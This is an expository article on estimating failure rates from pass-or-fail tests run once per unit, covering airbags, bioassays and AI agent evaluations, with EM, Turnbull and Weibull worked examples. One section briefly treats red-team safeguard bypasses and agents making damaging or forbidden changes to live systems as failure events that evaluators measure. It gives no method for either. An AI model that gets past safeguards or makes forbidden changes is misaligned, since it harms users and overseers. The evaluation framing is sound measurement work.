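# Estimating AI failure and capability rates from tests that can be run only once

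## What a one-shot test records

A one-shot device is a product that works only once, because using it destroys it or leaves it in need of a rebuild. Airbags, fuses, missiles and fire extinguishers are the usual examples. To find out whether a ten-year-old airbag still works, an engineer has to fire it. If it fails to inflate, it stopped working at some earlier age that nobody observed. If it inflates, it would have lasted longer, but nobody can learn how much longer. Reliability engineers therefore fire many airbags of different ages and use the number of failures at each age to estimate how the chance of failure grows.

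More generally, a one-shot test is any test that yields one pass-or-fail outcome per unit and can't be repeated on that unit. *Robust Estimators and Test-Statistics for One-Shot Device Testing Under the Exponential Distribution* (Balakrishnan, Castilla and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of cancer experiments in which a researcher checks each animal for a tumour only once. Statisticians call the resulting records current status data. Some tests of AI systems also produce such data. An AI agent (a language model equipped with tools so that it can carry out a task by itself) attempts a task once, and the evaluator records whether it succeeded.

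### The hidden failure time

Let T be the age at which a particular airbag stops working, and let t be the inspection point, here the age at which the engineer fires it. In other tests the inspection point is a dose, or the length of a task. The outcome is an indicator, δ, which equals 1 if T ≤ t and 0 if T > t. The engineer records t and δ, and never T. Jewell and van der Laan (2002), in *Current Status Data*, describe this as an extreme form of interval censoring, where censoring means knowing only a range in which a value lies. A unit that failed is left-censored, since its T lies somewhere below t. A unit that survived is right-censored, since its T lies somewhere above. (Newcomers should beware of the introduction to González, Jaenada and Pardo (2025), in *Robust statistical inference for accelerated life-tests with one-shot devices under log-logistic distributions*, which has the two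 labels the wrong way round. The formulas that follow it are the standard ones.)

Now let F(t) be the probability that a unit has failed by t. The survival function, S(t) = 1 − F(t), is the probability that it has not. Each failure therefore has probability F(t) and each survival has probability 1 − F(t). If the units fail independently of one another, the probability of the whole set of outcomes is a product with one factor per unit:

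L(F) = ∏ F(tᵢ)^δᵢ × [1 − F(tᵢ)]^(1 − δᵢ)

This product is the likelihood. The maximum likelihood estimate is the F, or the set of parameters in an assumed formula for F, that maximizes the likelihood. In an example that Balakrishnan and colleagues take from earlier work by Balakrishnan and Ling, testers set off ten devices at inspection time 10, at the lowest of three temperatures, and three failed. Those ten devices contribute the factor F(10)³ × [1 − F(10)]⁷, which is largest when F(10) is 0.3, the observed fraction of failures. With many inspection points and several parameters, the maximum is harder to find, and statisticians often use the EM algorithm, which treats each T as hidden data.

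### Four records of the same five units

The easiest way to see how much a one-shot test leaves out is to compare it with better records of the same units. *Estimation and Testing with Current Status Data* (Wellner, 2006) gives an example with five units, inspected at times 0.4, 0.7, 1.3, 1.5 and 2.0 respectively. The first, third and fourth units had failed by their inspection times, and the other two had not. Suppose their true failure times were 0.3, 1.6, 0.9, 1.2 and 2.6. The table shows what four kinds of observer would record, where (L, R] means that the failure time T is above L and at most R.

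| Unit | Exact record | Right-censored record: someone watches until 1.5 | Interval-censored record: checks at 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 and 2.0 | Current status record: one check per unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.3 | (0, 0.5] | failed by 0.4: (0, 0.4] |
| 2 | 1.6 | above 1.5 | (1.5, 2.0] | working at 0.7: (0.7, ∞) |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 | (0.5, 1.0] | failed by 1.3: (0, 1.3] |
| 4 | 1.2 | 1.2 | (1.0, 1.5] | failed by 1.5: (0, 1.5] |
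| 5 | 2.6 | above 1.5 | (2.0, ∞) | working at 2.0: (2.0, ∞) |
| Factor in the likelihood | density of T at the failure time | density if someone saw the failure, otherwise S(1.5) | F(R) − F(L) | F(t) or 1 − F(t) |

Right-censored records are the most familiar kind. A disk drive that is still running when its owner last reports on it is right-censored, and *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) points out that dropping such drives from the analysis would make drives look less reliable than they are. A right-censored data set still contains exact failure times for the units that failed under observation, but a current status data set contains no exact failure times. In the last column, every range begins at zero or runs to infinity, and the range for unit 4 is wide enough to include a failure on the first day.

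### When a test of an AI system is one-shot

A language model can be tested repeatedly, whereas an airbag is used up when it fires. The model's weights, the numbers set by training, are stored in a file, and an evaluator can copy the file and run the same task again from the same starting state. Evaluators do this routinely. METR, a research organisation that measures what AI agents can do, has published two sets of results, one with 170 tasks and one with 228. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, counts 41,629 separate runs in the first and 24,008 in the second, spread over several dozen models. A single attempt per task is therefore usually a choice about money or time, and the evaluator could run the task again. Four circumstances make a test one-shot in a stronger sense.

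A leak can make a test unrepeatable. Once a question has reached the public, or a developer who may train on it, a later model can answer it from memory. Testers could still put the question to the same model again if its weights are frozen and it keeps no memory of the first attempt, but the question is no longer a fair test of its successors. Patching can also prevent a repeat, because it changes the system. If testers find a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards and the developer fixes the flaw, the version they tested is no longer in service, and the next release is a new unit.

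A run can also change the agent or its surroundings. An agent may carry memories from one session to the next, send email to real people or edit a live database. The test is then repeatable only if the evaluator can restore the earlier state. A sandboxed database can be restored from a saved copy, but the evaluator can't make a person forget an email they have read. Finally, a repeat may cost too much, as with a project that takes weeks and needs human participants or laboratory work. Such a test could be repeated with a larger budget.

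| Why the test is one-shot | Unit | Inspection point | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The question leaks | One unseen question paired with one model | Length of the question, in the time a skilled person needs | The answer is wrong |
| The developer patches the flaw | One release of the system, with its safeguards | Hours of attack allowed before the check | The safeguards have given way by then |
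| The run alters the system or its surroundings | The agent together with the state of its environment before the run | Operating time at which someone checks | The agent has made a damaging or forbidden change by then |
| A repeat costs too much | One full-scale trial | Length of the project assigned | The finished work does not meet the specification |

These results are current status data only if the evaluator knows just the outcome at the inspection point. Evaluators often know more. A red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) usually notices when the safeguards failed, so it can record an exact time if the attack worked and a right-censored time if it did not. Step-by-step logs of an agent's run can also provide failure times. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the METR team read the transcripts of 31 failed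 runs by a GPT-4 agent to sort the failures into types. If the readers had also marked the step after which each run could no longer succeed, they would have had failure times. Reducing such a log to pass or fail discards information for no benefit.

### Two readings of T for AI tasks

For an airbag, T is the age at which it stops working, but it is less clear what T means for an agent attempting a task. The literature contains two ideas of what it could be. Both measure a task by its human time, the time a skilled person needs to do it.

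On one reading, T is the point in the work at which the agent would first go wrong and not recover. The agent fails a task that takes a person t minutes if T ≤ t. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, reads METR's results this way. His explanation is that a long task consists of many steps, any one of which can end the attempt, so the agent runs a roughly constant risk for each minute of human work. This reading requires a short task to behave like the opening part of a longer one, which Zhao calls the prefix assumption. We cannot test this assumption with METR's data, because no task in them appears at two lengths.

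On the other reading, T is a ceiling, the greatest difficulty that the agent can manage. The idea is familiar from drug trials. *Using Limited Trial Evidence to Credibly Choose Treatment Dosage* (2023) gives each patient a threshold dose, with an adverse effect at that dose and above but not below it. Real agents' success rates decline gradually as tasks get longer, whereas an agent with one fixed ceiling for all tasks would succeed at every task below a certain length and fail at every task above it. Kwa and colleagues found that the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time is four to six times shorter than the length at which it succeeds half the time.

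The ceiling reading is consistent with this if human time is an imperfect measure of difficulty. Suppose a task's difficulty for the agent is log₂ t + e, where e is how much harder the task is than its length suggests. The agent fails when its ability a is no greater than this difficulty, so it fails when a ≤ log₂ t + e, or equivalently when t ≥ 2^(a − e). If we define T = 2^(a − e), the condition for failure is again T ≤ t, but the ceiling T now varies from task to task because e does. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, fit a model with a hidden difficulty of this kind. They estimate each task's difficulty from its human time and the results of every AI that attempted it.

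So under either interpretation, a failure at length t has probability F(t) and a success has probability 1 − F(t), and the likelihood is the same product as for the airbags. *Likelihood based inference for monotone response models* (2007) treats current status data as a special case of a yes-or-no outcome whose probability depends on a measured quantity, which need not be a time.

If agents go wrong partway through a task, a failed run contains sound work up to some point, and a supervisor who stepped in there might have saved it. There may be no such point if the task was beyond the agent from the start. Pass-or-fail data at one length per task can't show which of these is happening, however much is collected, because each possible set of results has the same probability under both explanations.

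### From a failure probability to a failure rate

Safety testers often want a failure rate, such as failures per year of service or per hour of an agent's work. Statisticians call the rate of failure at a given point, among units that have not yet failed, the hazard. A test with only one inspection point cannot measure it. Li and Li (2025), in *Efficient Inference for Time-to-Event Outcomes by Integrating Right-Censored and Current Status Data*, note that when every unit is inspected at the same fixed time, the data reduce to the fraction that failed by then. To estimate a rate from that fraction, the analyst has to assume how the hazard changes over time.

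The ten devices from earlier, three of which had failed by time 10, show how much depends on the assumption. A common choice is the Weibull curve, F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/s)^k], where s sets the scale and k the shape. The hazard is constant if k is 1, rises with age if k is larger and falls if k is smaller. Each curve below passes exactly through F(10) = 0.3.

| Assumed shape | Hazard at time 10 | Predicted failures by time 30 |
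|---|---|---|
| Falling hazard, k = ½ | 0.018 | 46% |
| Constant hazard, k = 1 | 0.036 | 66% |
| Rising hazard, k = 2 | 0.071 | 96% |

The three curves fit the observation perfectly, but their hazards at the inspection point differ by a factor of four. The testers also set off ten devices at time 30 at the same temperature, and seven failed. If the hazard were rising with k = 2, seven or fewer failures would occur less than one time in a hundred. If it were falling with k = ½, seven or more would occur about one time in nine, so the ten extra devices do not rule it out. Balakrishnan, Castilla and colleagues (2020), in *Divergence-based robust inference under proportional hazards model for one-shot device life-test*, warn that estimates from one-shot data can be very sensitive to a wrong choice of curve because the data contain no actual lifetimes.

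With inspection points spread over a range, an analyst can estimate F without assuming a formula, using only the fact that F cannot fall as t increases. For Wellner's five units, the outcomes in order are 1, 0, 1, 1, 0. The method averages neighbouring outcomes wherever they go down, which gives an F of 1/2 at the first two inspection points and 2/3 at the other three. The estimate is flat except where it jumps, so it has no usable slope for calculating a hazard. It also improves slowly as data accumulate. According to Li and Li, its typical error shrinks with the cube root of the number of units, compared with the square root for right-censored data. Halving the error therefore takes about eight times as many units, rather than four times as many.

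### Independent inspection

All of this requires the inspection point to be independent of T. Wellner writes the probability of a record as F(t)^δ × [1 − F(t)]^(1 − δ) × g(t), where g describes how often each inspection point occurs. Because g does not involve F, it drops out of the estimation. If inspectors tend to reach the weaker units earlier, independence fails, and the fraction that failed among units inspected at t may be quite different from F(t) for the whole population.

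It is often enough to assume a weaker condition, that the inspection point is independent of T among units that are alike in everything the analyst knows about them. Wolock, Jacob and colleagues (2024) relied on this condition in *Investigating symptom duration using current status data*, a study of how long COVID-19 symptoms last. The University of Washington sent people a survey at least 28 days after a positive test, and each respondent reported once whether the symptoms had gone. People with other illnesses might both answer sooner and stay ill for longer, so the researchers estimated the chance of recovery at each response time given what they knew about a person's health, then averaged over everyone who had received the survey. They estimated that the share with symptoms was 19% after 30 days and 7% after 90. If something they had not measured also linked response time to symptom duration,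 those figures would be off, and the researchers could not tell from the survey data by how much. They could only assume different strengths of the link and see how far the estimates moved.

An engineer can satisfy the condition by choosing at random the age at which to fire each airbag. An AI evaluator can do the same with hours of attack or operating time, but can't assign task length at random because it is a property of the task. Zhao therefore has to assume that, apart from the effect of length itself, short and long tasks have the same distribution of difficulty. If the long tasks in a collection come from a field in which agents are weak, part of the fitted curve's decline with length will be due to the difference between fields. An evaluator who knows each task's field can compare tasks within the same field. Otherwise, the evaluator can build versions of the same task at several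 lengths.

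## Mathematical results: estimating a constant failure rate with EM

The simplest assumption about F is that the hazard is constant. A working unit is then equally likely to fail in the next hour whatever its age, and a new unit survives to time t with probability S(t) = e^(−λt), where λ is the failure rate and 1/λ is the mean lifetime. Ord makes this assumption about AI agents. *EM algorithm for one-shot device testing under the exponential distribution* (Balakrishnan and Ling, 2012) makes the same assumption about one-shot devices and uses the EM algorithm to estimate λ.

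When every unit has the same inspection point, a formula gives the estimate of λ directly. For the ten devices in the earlier example, the estimate of F(10) was 0.3, and solving 1 − e^(−10λ) = 0.3 gives λ = −ln(0.7)/10, or about 0.0357. With several inspection points there is usually no such formula, so Balakrishnan and Ling used EM. The ten-device example is still useful for learning EM because we already know the right answer.

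### The two steps

Suppose first that an engineer could see all n lifetimes, T₁ to Tₙ. Each would contribute a density λe^(−λT) to the likelihood, and the logarithm of the product would be

n ln λ − λ(T₁ + … + Tₙ).

If the lifetimes were known, the likelihood would be largest when λ equals n divided by their sum. A one-shot test doesn't reveal any of these lifetimes. EM therefore starts from a provisional value of λ, calculates the expected value of each lifetime given the unit's outcome, and puts those expected values into the formula. It then repeats these steps with the new λ.

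The averaging is the expectation step, or E-step. Under a constant hazard, a survivor at time t has the same expected remaining lifetime as a new unit, 1/λ, so its expected total lifetime is t + 1/λ.

The expected lifetime of a failed unit, call it A, follows from the fact that the two groups together must average 1/λ:

1/λ = (1 − e^(−λt)) × A + e^(−λt) × (t + 1/λ).

Solving for A gives

A = 1/λ − t e^(−λt) / (1 − e^(−λt)).

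*A quantile variant of the EM algorithm and its application* (Park, 2012) derives a general formula for a lifetime that lies between a and b. Both results above are special cases, with a = t and b = ∞ for a survivor, and a = 0 and b = t for a failure.

The maximization step, or M-step, is then a single division. If r of the n units failed,

new λ = n / [r × A + (n − r) × (t + 1/λ)].

Substituting average lifetimes for real ones works here because the log-likelihood depends on the lifetimes T only through their sum. In general, the E-step has to average the whole log-likelihood over the hidden data, which can be much harder.

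### Ten units, three failures

For the ten units inspected at t = 10, EM can start from λ = 0.05, a mean lifetime of 20. Each of the seven survivors then has an expected lifetime of 10 + 20 = 30, and each of the three failures has an expected lifetime of 20 − 10 × 0.6065/0.3935 ≈ 4.59. The ten expected lifetimes add up to about 223.8, so the new rate is 10/223.8 ≈ 0.0447. The table continues the iteration. Its last column gives the probability of exactly three failures in ten under each row's λ.

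| Step | λ | Expected lifetime, failed unit | Expected lifetime, survivor | Probability of three failures in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.0500 | 4.59 | 30.0 | 22.1% |
| 1 | 0.0447 | 4.63 | 32.4 | 24.6% |
| 2 | 0.0416 | 4.65 | 34.1 | 25.7% |
| 3 | 0.0396 | 4.67 | 35.2 | 26.2% |
| 5 | 0.0375 | 4.69 | 36.6 | 26.6% |
| 10 | 0.0360 | 4.70 | 37.8 | 26.7% |
| Limit | 0.0357 | 4.70 | 38.0 | 26.7% |

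Almost all the change is in the survivors' column. A failed unit's lifetime is between 0 and 10, so its expected lifetime stays a little under 5 as λ changes. A survivor's expected lifetime depends heavily on λ, the quantity the engineer is trying to estimate.

Some algebra shows where the sequence must end. Writing m for the mean lifetime 1/λ, one full cycle amounts to

new m = m + 7 − 3/(e^(10/m) − 1).

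The value stops changing when e^(10/m) − 1 = 3/7, or equivalently e^(−10λ) = 0.7. So λ converges to exactly −ln(0.7)/10, the same answer as the direct calculation.

### Why a step cannot lower the likelihood

The values in the last column of the table never fall because no EM cycle can reduce the likelihood of the observed data, whatever the model. Dempster, Laird and Rubin (1977) proved this in *Maximum Likelihood from Incomplete Data via the EM Algorithm*, which also gave the method its name.

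Their argument splits the log-likelihood in two. The density of the complete data equals the probability of the observed outcomes times the density of the hidden lifetimes given those outcomes. Taking logarithms, and averaging over the hidden lifetimes with the old λ, gives

ln L(new λ) = Q(new λ) − H(new λ).

Q is the average log-likelihood of the complete data. The M-step maximizes Q, so Q cannot decrease. H is the average log density of the hidden lifetimes given the outcomes, with the average taken under the old λ. By Jensen's inequality, if lifetimes come from one distribution, no other distribution gives them a higher average log density. H is therefore highest when the new λ equals the old one, so it cannot increase. It follows that Q − H cannot decrease.

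EM never lowers the likelihood, but it can still converge to a point that isn't the maximum. Dempster and colleagues showed only that if EM converges, it converges to a point where the slope of the likelihood is zero. With a constant failure rate, the only such point is the maximum, as long as the data contain both failures and survivors. This is because each failure adds ln(1 − e^(−λt)) to the log-likelihood, which is strictly concave in λ, and each survivor adds −λt, which is linear, so the sum has a single peak. Wu (1983) proved in *On the Convergence Properties of the EM Algorithm* that when the likelihood has a single peak and a smoothness condition holds, EM always converges to the maximum likelihood estimate.

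In harder models, the likelihood may have several peaks, for example when a batch mixes weak and strong units and nobody knows which are which. EM can then stop at the nearest peak even though a higher one exists. It can also fail to reach a peak at all. If the analyst starts both groups at the same failure rate, the E-step gives every unit the same probability of belonging to the first group. Both rates then receive identical updates, so the two estimates never separate. The usual precaution is to run EM from many starting values and keep the result with the highest likelihood.

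### Why EM can be slow

In the ten-unit example, EM takes 14 steps to reach an estimate that rounds to 0.0357. Near the limit, each step removes about 30% of the remaining error, so each further decimal digit takes six or seven steps.

Dempster and colleagues illustrate much faster convergence with data that the statistician C. R. Rao had used, in which 197 animals fall into four categories with counts of 125, 18, 20 and 34. A genetic model gives the categories the probabilities ½ + π/4, (1 − π)/4, (1 − π)/4 and π/4, where π is to be estimated. Because the first probability is a sum, they treat that category as two that the observer could not tell apart. Starting from 0.5, EM moves to 0.608, then 0.624, and converges to 0.627. From about the third step on, each cycle leaves roughly 13% of the previous error.

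The two examples differ in how much information is missing. Near convergence, each EM step multiplies the remaining error by the fraction of information that is missing. Knowing how the 125 animals split would add little to the information about π already in the counts, whereas the one-shot test lacks 70% of the information about λ that ten exact lifetimes would have provided. If the engineer had inspected so early that only one unit in ten had failed, about 90% would be missing, and EM would need about 22 steps for each additional decimal digit of accuracy.

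The analyst has some choice over what to treat as missing because, as Dempster and colleagues note, many different sets of complete data can lead to the same observations. In *A simple and efficient EM-algorithm for one-shot device data analysis*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2025) treat only the number of failures between successive inspection times as missing, instead of every lifetime. In their simulations, this version converged much faster than the traditional one and found the maximum likelihood estimate every time. The traditional version sometimes failed because an expectation it needed did not exist.

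### Other routes to the same estimate

Newton's method and Fisher scoring maximize the same likelihood as EM. Newton's method divides the slope of the log-likelihood by its curvature to decide how far to move, and Fisher scoring replaces that curvature with its average over repeated experiments. From λ = 0.05, Fisher scoring goes to 0.0346 and then to 0.0357, so it needs two steps where EM needs 14.

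Newton's method is faster than EM, but it can overshoot to a negative failure rate, which is meaningless. If the analyst starts at λ = 0.1, Newton's first step goes to −0.09. EM's first step goes to 0.066, and the estimate keeps decreasing from there. EM can never produce a negative rate, because it divides a number of units by a sum of positive lifetimes.

These methods all get the same information from the data, so the choice between them is a matter of convenience. EM adds no information when it fills in the lifetimes. The survivors' expected lifetime of 38 in the last row of the table follows from the fitted rate and the assumption of constant hazard, and no unit was observed beyond age 10. If the hazard rises steeply after that age, the survivors will fail much sooner than 38, and we couldn't detect this from the ten outcomes, with or without EM.

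### Standard errors

Treating the filled-in lifetimes as real data would also understate the uncertainty in the estimate of λ. With ten observed lifetimes, the standard error would be about λ/√10, or 0.011. The standard error from the one-shot test is nearly twice that.

The correct standard error comes from the information, which measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves at its peak. A sharp peak means that slightly different values of λ fit noticeably worse. The standard error is approximately one divided by the square root of the information. Newton's method computes the curvature as it runs, but EM does not, and *Standard Errors For EM Estimation* lists this as one of EM's drawbacks. The paper considers two numerical remedies. One differentiates the slope of the log-likelihood. The other measures how strongly the output of an EM step responds to its input and converts that response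 into a curvature.

A third remedy is a formula by the statistician Thomas Louis. According to the textbook chapter *Missing Information Principle*, the observed information is the complete information minus the missing information. For a constant failure rate, the complete information is 1/λ² per unit, and the missing information is the variance of the unit's hidden lifetime given its outcome.

At the fitted rate, 1/λ² is 786, so ten exact lifetimes would provide information of 7,861. A survivor's remaining lifetime is exponential with a variance of 786, which equals the information from one exact lifetime, so survivors contribute no information. A failure's lifetime lies between 0 and 10 and has a variance of 8.3. The missing information is the sum of these variances, 7 × 786 + 3 × 8.3, or about 5,527, which leaves 2,333. The standard error is 1/√2333 = 0.0207.

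Without the survivors, the estimate of λ would be infinite, but they add no curvature to the log-likelihood. Each survivor's term is a straight line in λ, so it moves the peak toward lower rates without making it sharper.

With an estimate of 0.0357 and a standard error of 0.0207, the usual 95% interval (the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors) runs from −0.005 to 0.076. It includes negative rates, which are impossible, because the likelihood from ten units is far from symmetrical. Working with the logarithm of λ avoids negative rates and gives an interval from 0.011 to 0.111. This case is also simple enough for an exact method. The standard exact interval for a proportion of three in ten is 0.067 to 0.652, which translates to failure rates from 0.007 to 0.106. Both the logarithmic and the exact interval leave the rate uncertain by a factor of about three or more in each direction.

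For models with several parameters, *Inference for One-Shot Device Testing Data* (Ling, 2012) describes intervals based on the observed information, transformations like the logarithm, the jackknife and the parametric bootstrap. The jackknife re-estimates the parameters with some of the data left out each time. The parametric bootstrap simulates many new data sets from the fitted model and measures the spread of their estimates. Small tests cause problems for the bootstrap too. With ten units and a failure probability of 0.3, about 3% of the simulated data sets would contain no failures and give an estimated failure rate of zero. When the averages in Louis's formula are too hard to calculate, analysts can approximate them by random sampling. *Computing an empirical Fisher information matrix estimate in latent variable models* reviews this approach.

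### The best single inspection point

The engineer can do something about the missing information before the test starts, by choosing t well. A single inspection has two outcomes, with probabilities F and 1 − F, and carries information 1/[F(1 − F)] about F. To convert this into information about λ, multiply by the square of the rate at which F changes with λ, which is t e^(−λt). The result is

t² e^(−2λt) / [(1 − e^(−λt)) e^(−λt)] = t² / (e^(λt) − 1).

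For the ten units, this gives 10 × 100/(3/7) = 2,333, which agrees with Louis's formula. Dividing the information in a single one-shot test by 1/λ², the information in an exact lifetime, gives the test's efficiency, (λt)²/(e^(λt) − 1).

| λt | Units that fail | Information relative to an exact lifetime | One-shot tests needed to match ten exact lifetimes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 9.5% | 105 |
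| 0.36 | 30% | 30% | 34 |
| 0.5 | 39% | 39% | 26 |
| 1 | 63% | 58% | 17 |
| 1.59 | 80% | 65% | 15 |
| 2 | 86% | 63% | 16 |
| 3 | 95% | 47% | 21 |
| 5 | 99% | 17% | 59 |

An inspection is inefficient if it comes so early that nearly every unit survives, or so late that nearly every unit has failed. In the upper rows, where failures are rare, the share of information almost equals the share of failures, so each failure gives about as much information as one exact lifetime. An engineer therefore learns little about λ from a test with two failures, even if it used up a thousand units.

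The information is greatest where its derivative with respect to t is zero. This gives λt = 2(1 − e^(−λt)), so λt is about 1.59. The share of units that have failed by then is half of λt, or about 80%. In the ten-unit example, the best time to inspect would have been around t = 45, if λ really is 0.0357.

Biologists have used the same result for decades, because counting bacteria by dilution leads to the same likelihood. A laboratory dilutes a suspension, takes samples and records only whether anything grows in each one. A sample stays sterile with probability e^(−x), where x is the mean number of organisms per sample, so a sterile sample corresponds to a surviving unit. Finney, in *The Estimation of Bacterial Densities from Dilution Series*, concludes that samples with about 1.6 organisms each are the most useful, and tabulates the weight to give each sample at other densities. Those weights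 are the efficiencies given above. Balakrishnan and colleagues derive the same efficiencies for devices tested at several temperatures, where the efficiency at each inspection point determines how much that point adds to the information about the effect of temperature.

The same mathematics applies to pooled testing for disease. If a laboratory mixes samples from N people and tests the mixture once, the pool size N takes the place of the inspection time. Brault, Mallein and Rupprecht (2021), in *Group testing as a strategy for COVID-19 epidemiological monitoring and community surveillance*, calculate how many error-free tests it would take to measure an infection rate of 3% to within 0.2 percentage points. It would take 29,100 tests on single people, 1,561 on pools of 30, 1,349 on pools of 50, 1,884 on pools of 100 and 10,378 on pools of 200. The optimum is close to 50. Pools of 30 or 100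 need less than 40% more tests than pools of 50, but pools of 200 need almost eight times as many because nearly every pool is positive.

This advice is hard to follow because the best t depends on λ, which the test is meant to estimate. Finney illustrates the problem with an experiment on bacterial spores in potato flour. The laboratory had taken 5 samples at each of ten dilutions, each half as strong as the one before, and the estimate was about 31 spores per cubic centimetre. An experimenter who had guessed 40 in advance could have put all 50 samples into the five most useful dilutions, raising the information from 11.9 to 21.7. With a guess of 4, the same strategy would have concentrated the samples at the wrong dilutions and lowered the information to 10.3. A guess of 1 or 1,000 might have ruined the experiment. Finney therefore advises spreading the dilutions widely unless the prior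 guess is reliable.

Brault and colleagues suggest testing in rounds instead. The laboratory starts from a rough guess, tests a batch, updates the estimate and adjusts the pool size for the next batch. The same approach would suit any one-shot test in which the units don't all have to be used at once.

### The Weibull curve and its shape

Testing every unit at λt = 1.59 is the best plan only if the hazard is constant, and testing at a single age provides no way to check that. The Weibull curve, F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/s)^k], allows the hazard to change with age. Its hazard is (k/s)(t/s)^(k − 1), which is constant at 1/s when the shape k is 1 and proportional to age when k is 2. When k is below 1, the hazard falls with age, which suits a batch in which defective units fail early and leave the sound ones behind. The scale s is the age by which 63% of units have failed, whatever the value of k.

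EM still works in principle, but both steps are harder. The complete-data log-likelihood now involves ln T and T^k, and Park finds their averages over a hidden lifetime extremely difficult to write explicitly. One solution is to draw many random lifetimes from the right range and average the terms over them. Park instead uses K evenly spaced quantiles of the hidden lifetime's distribution, which for K = 10 are the 5th, 15th, ..., 95th percentiles. The error in the average then shrinks in proportion to 1/K², compared with 1/√K for K random draws. Park compared the two methods on samples of 20 lifetimes from a Weibull curve with k fixed at 2 and the five longest lifetimes censored. Ten quantiles did about as well as 10,000 random draws, and the simulation took 2 seconds instead of 204. When k is unknown, the M-step also needs a numerical search for it, but Park proves that the solution is unique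 under mild conditions.

No refinement of the algorithm can recover k from a single inspection point. Taking logarithms of the survival function twice turns the Weibull curve into a straight line:

ln[−ln S(t)] = k ln t − k ln s.

A single inspection point determines only one point on the line, so it cannot determine the slope, k. One point is enough in Finney's dilution problem because the organisms are scattered randomly through the liquid, which means the slope is known in advance to be 1. For devices there is usually no such theory. If an analyst runs EM anyway, it will settle on values of s and k that reproduce the observed failure fraction, but different starting values may lead to a different pair with exactly the same likelihood. The output looks like an ordinary estimate, but the analyst can detect the problem from the information matrix (the version of the information for several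 parameters), which has no inverse and so yields no standard errors.

Two inspection points are enough to fix the line. At the lowest temperature in Balakrishnan and Ling's example, three devices in ten had failed at time 10 and seven in ten at time 30. The values of ln(−ln S) are −1.03 and 0.19, and dividing their difference by ln 3 gives k = 1.11, close to a constant hazard. But the standard error of k is about 0.64. A falling hazard with k = ½ and a rising one with k = 2 are both compatible with the twenty outcomes. (The earlier comparison seemed to rule out k = 2, but it treated F(10) as exactly 0.3, when that figure too came from only ten devices.)

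A two-parameter Weibull curve can fit any two points exactly if the failure fraction rises between them, so checking the Weibull assumption requires a third point. The testers also fired ten devices at time 20 at this temperature. The fitted curve predicts between five and six failures, but three devices failed. If the curve were right, three or fewer failures would occur about one time in eight, so the result is not strong evidence against it. Checking is harder if the shape also varies with conditions. *Expectation Maximization Algorithm for One Shot Device Accelerated Life Testing* (Balakrishnan and Ling, 2013) allows for this by letting both s and k change with the stress on the device.

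The spacing of the inspection points matters as much as their number, because the standard error of k is inversely proportional to the logarithm of the ratio of the two times. If the second group of ten had been fired at time 15 instead of 30, the standard error would have been about 1.9, and we could have learned almost nothing about the shape from the data. With the points at 10 and 30, an engineer would have to use up about 66 devices at each to get a standard error of 0.25, which is just enough to tell k = 1 from k = ½.

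## Mathematical results: hidden intervals, causes and immunity

Checking a Weibull curve takes at least three inspection points and many units. An analyst who prefers not to assume a curve can apply EM to a hidden label instead of a hidden lifetime. The label, called a latent indicator, may be the interval in which a unit failed, the cause of its failure, or whether it could fail at all. The E-step divides each unit among the labels it might have, in proportion to their current probabilities, and the M-step treats those fractions as counts.

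### The interval in which a unit failed

Suppose an engineer fires ten units at each of four successive inspection times, t₁ to t₄, and 1, 4, 3 and 8 of them fail. The four times divide the time axis into five intervals, the last of which runs from t₄ to infinity. Let p₁ to p₅ be the probabilities that a unit fails in each interval, so that the probability of failure by t₂ is F(t₂) = p₁ + p₂. The five probabilities must add up to 1, but they need not follow any other formula.

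If the engineer knew the right interval for all 40 units, the estimate of each p would be the fraction of units in that interval. The actual records only rule intervals out. A unit that failed by t₂ belongs to interval 1 or 2, and a unit that survived t₂ belongs to interval 3, 4 or 5. Turnbull (1976), in *The Empirical Distribution Function with Arbitrarily Grouped, Censored, and Truncated Data*, found the estimate by repeating two steps, which Korley (2025), in *Robust Survival Estimation under Interval Censoring*, writes in the modern notation of EM:

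- E-step: unit i's share in interval j = pⱼ / (sum of the p's for all intervals that unit i's record allows), or zero if the record rules out interval j.
- M-step: new pⱼ = the average of these shares over all n units.

The calculation starts with p = 0.2 for every interval. The one failure at t₁ must belong to interval 1. Each of the four failures at t₂ adds a half to interval 1's count, each of the three at t₃ adds a third, and each of the eight at t₄ adds a quarter. The total for interval 1 is therefore 1 + 2 + 1 + 2 = 6 of the 40 units, and its new probability is 0.15.

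| | Up to t₁ | t₁ to t₂ | t₂ to t₃ | t₃ to t₄ | After t₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.200 |
| After one cycle | 0.150 | 0.181 | 0.181 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| Limit | 0.100 | 0.250 | 0 | 0.450 | 0.200 |

Turnbull calls a set of probabilities self-consistent if another cycle leaves it unchanged. Let dⱼ be the rate at which the log-likelihood changes as a little probability is added to interval j and all the p's are rescaled to sum to 1. Turnbull showed that each cycle multiplies pⱼ by 1 + dⱼ/n, so an interval gains probability exactly when a gain would raise the likelihood. At the maximum likelihood estimate, dⱼ is zero for every interval that has any probability, so the estimate is self-consistent.

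The algorithm updates each interval's probability by multiplying it, so a probability that starts at zero stays at zero. *Maximum Approximate Bernstein Likelihood Estimation in Proportional Hazard Model for Interval-Censored Data* (2019) repeats an example by Gentleman and Geyer that is equivalent to inspecting three units at time 1, of which one had failed, and three at time 2, of which two had failed. The maximum likelihood estimates of the probability of failure by each time are 1/3 and 2/3. If the analyst starts with zero probability of failure between times 1 and 2, the algorithm converges to 1/2 at both times, which is self-consistent but has a lower likelihood. Starting with a positive probability in every interval avoids this.

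The algorithm can converge slowly when the correct probability for an interval is zero. In the 40-unit example, each cycle near the limit removes about 5% of the probability remaining between t₂ and t₃, so each further decimal digit takes about 41 cycles. Turnbull gives a worse case, equivalent to testing two units at each of two inspection points and seeing one of each pair fail. The probability of the middle interval starts at 1/3 and is 1/(3 + k) after k cycles, so it takes 97 cycles to fall to 0.01 and 997 to fall to 0.001.

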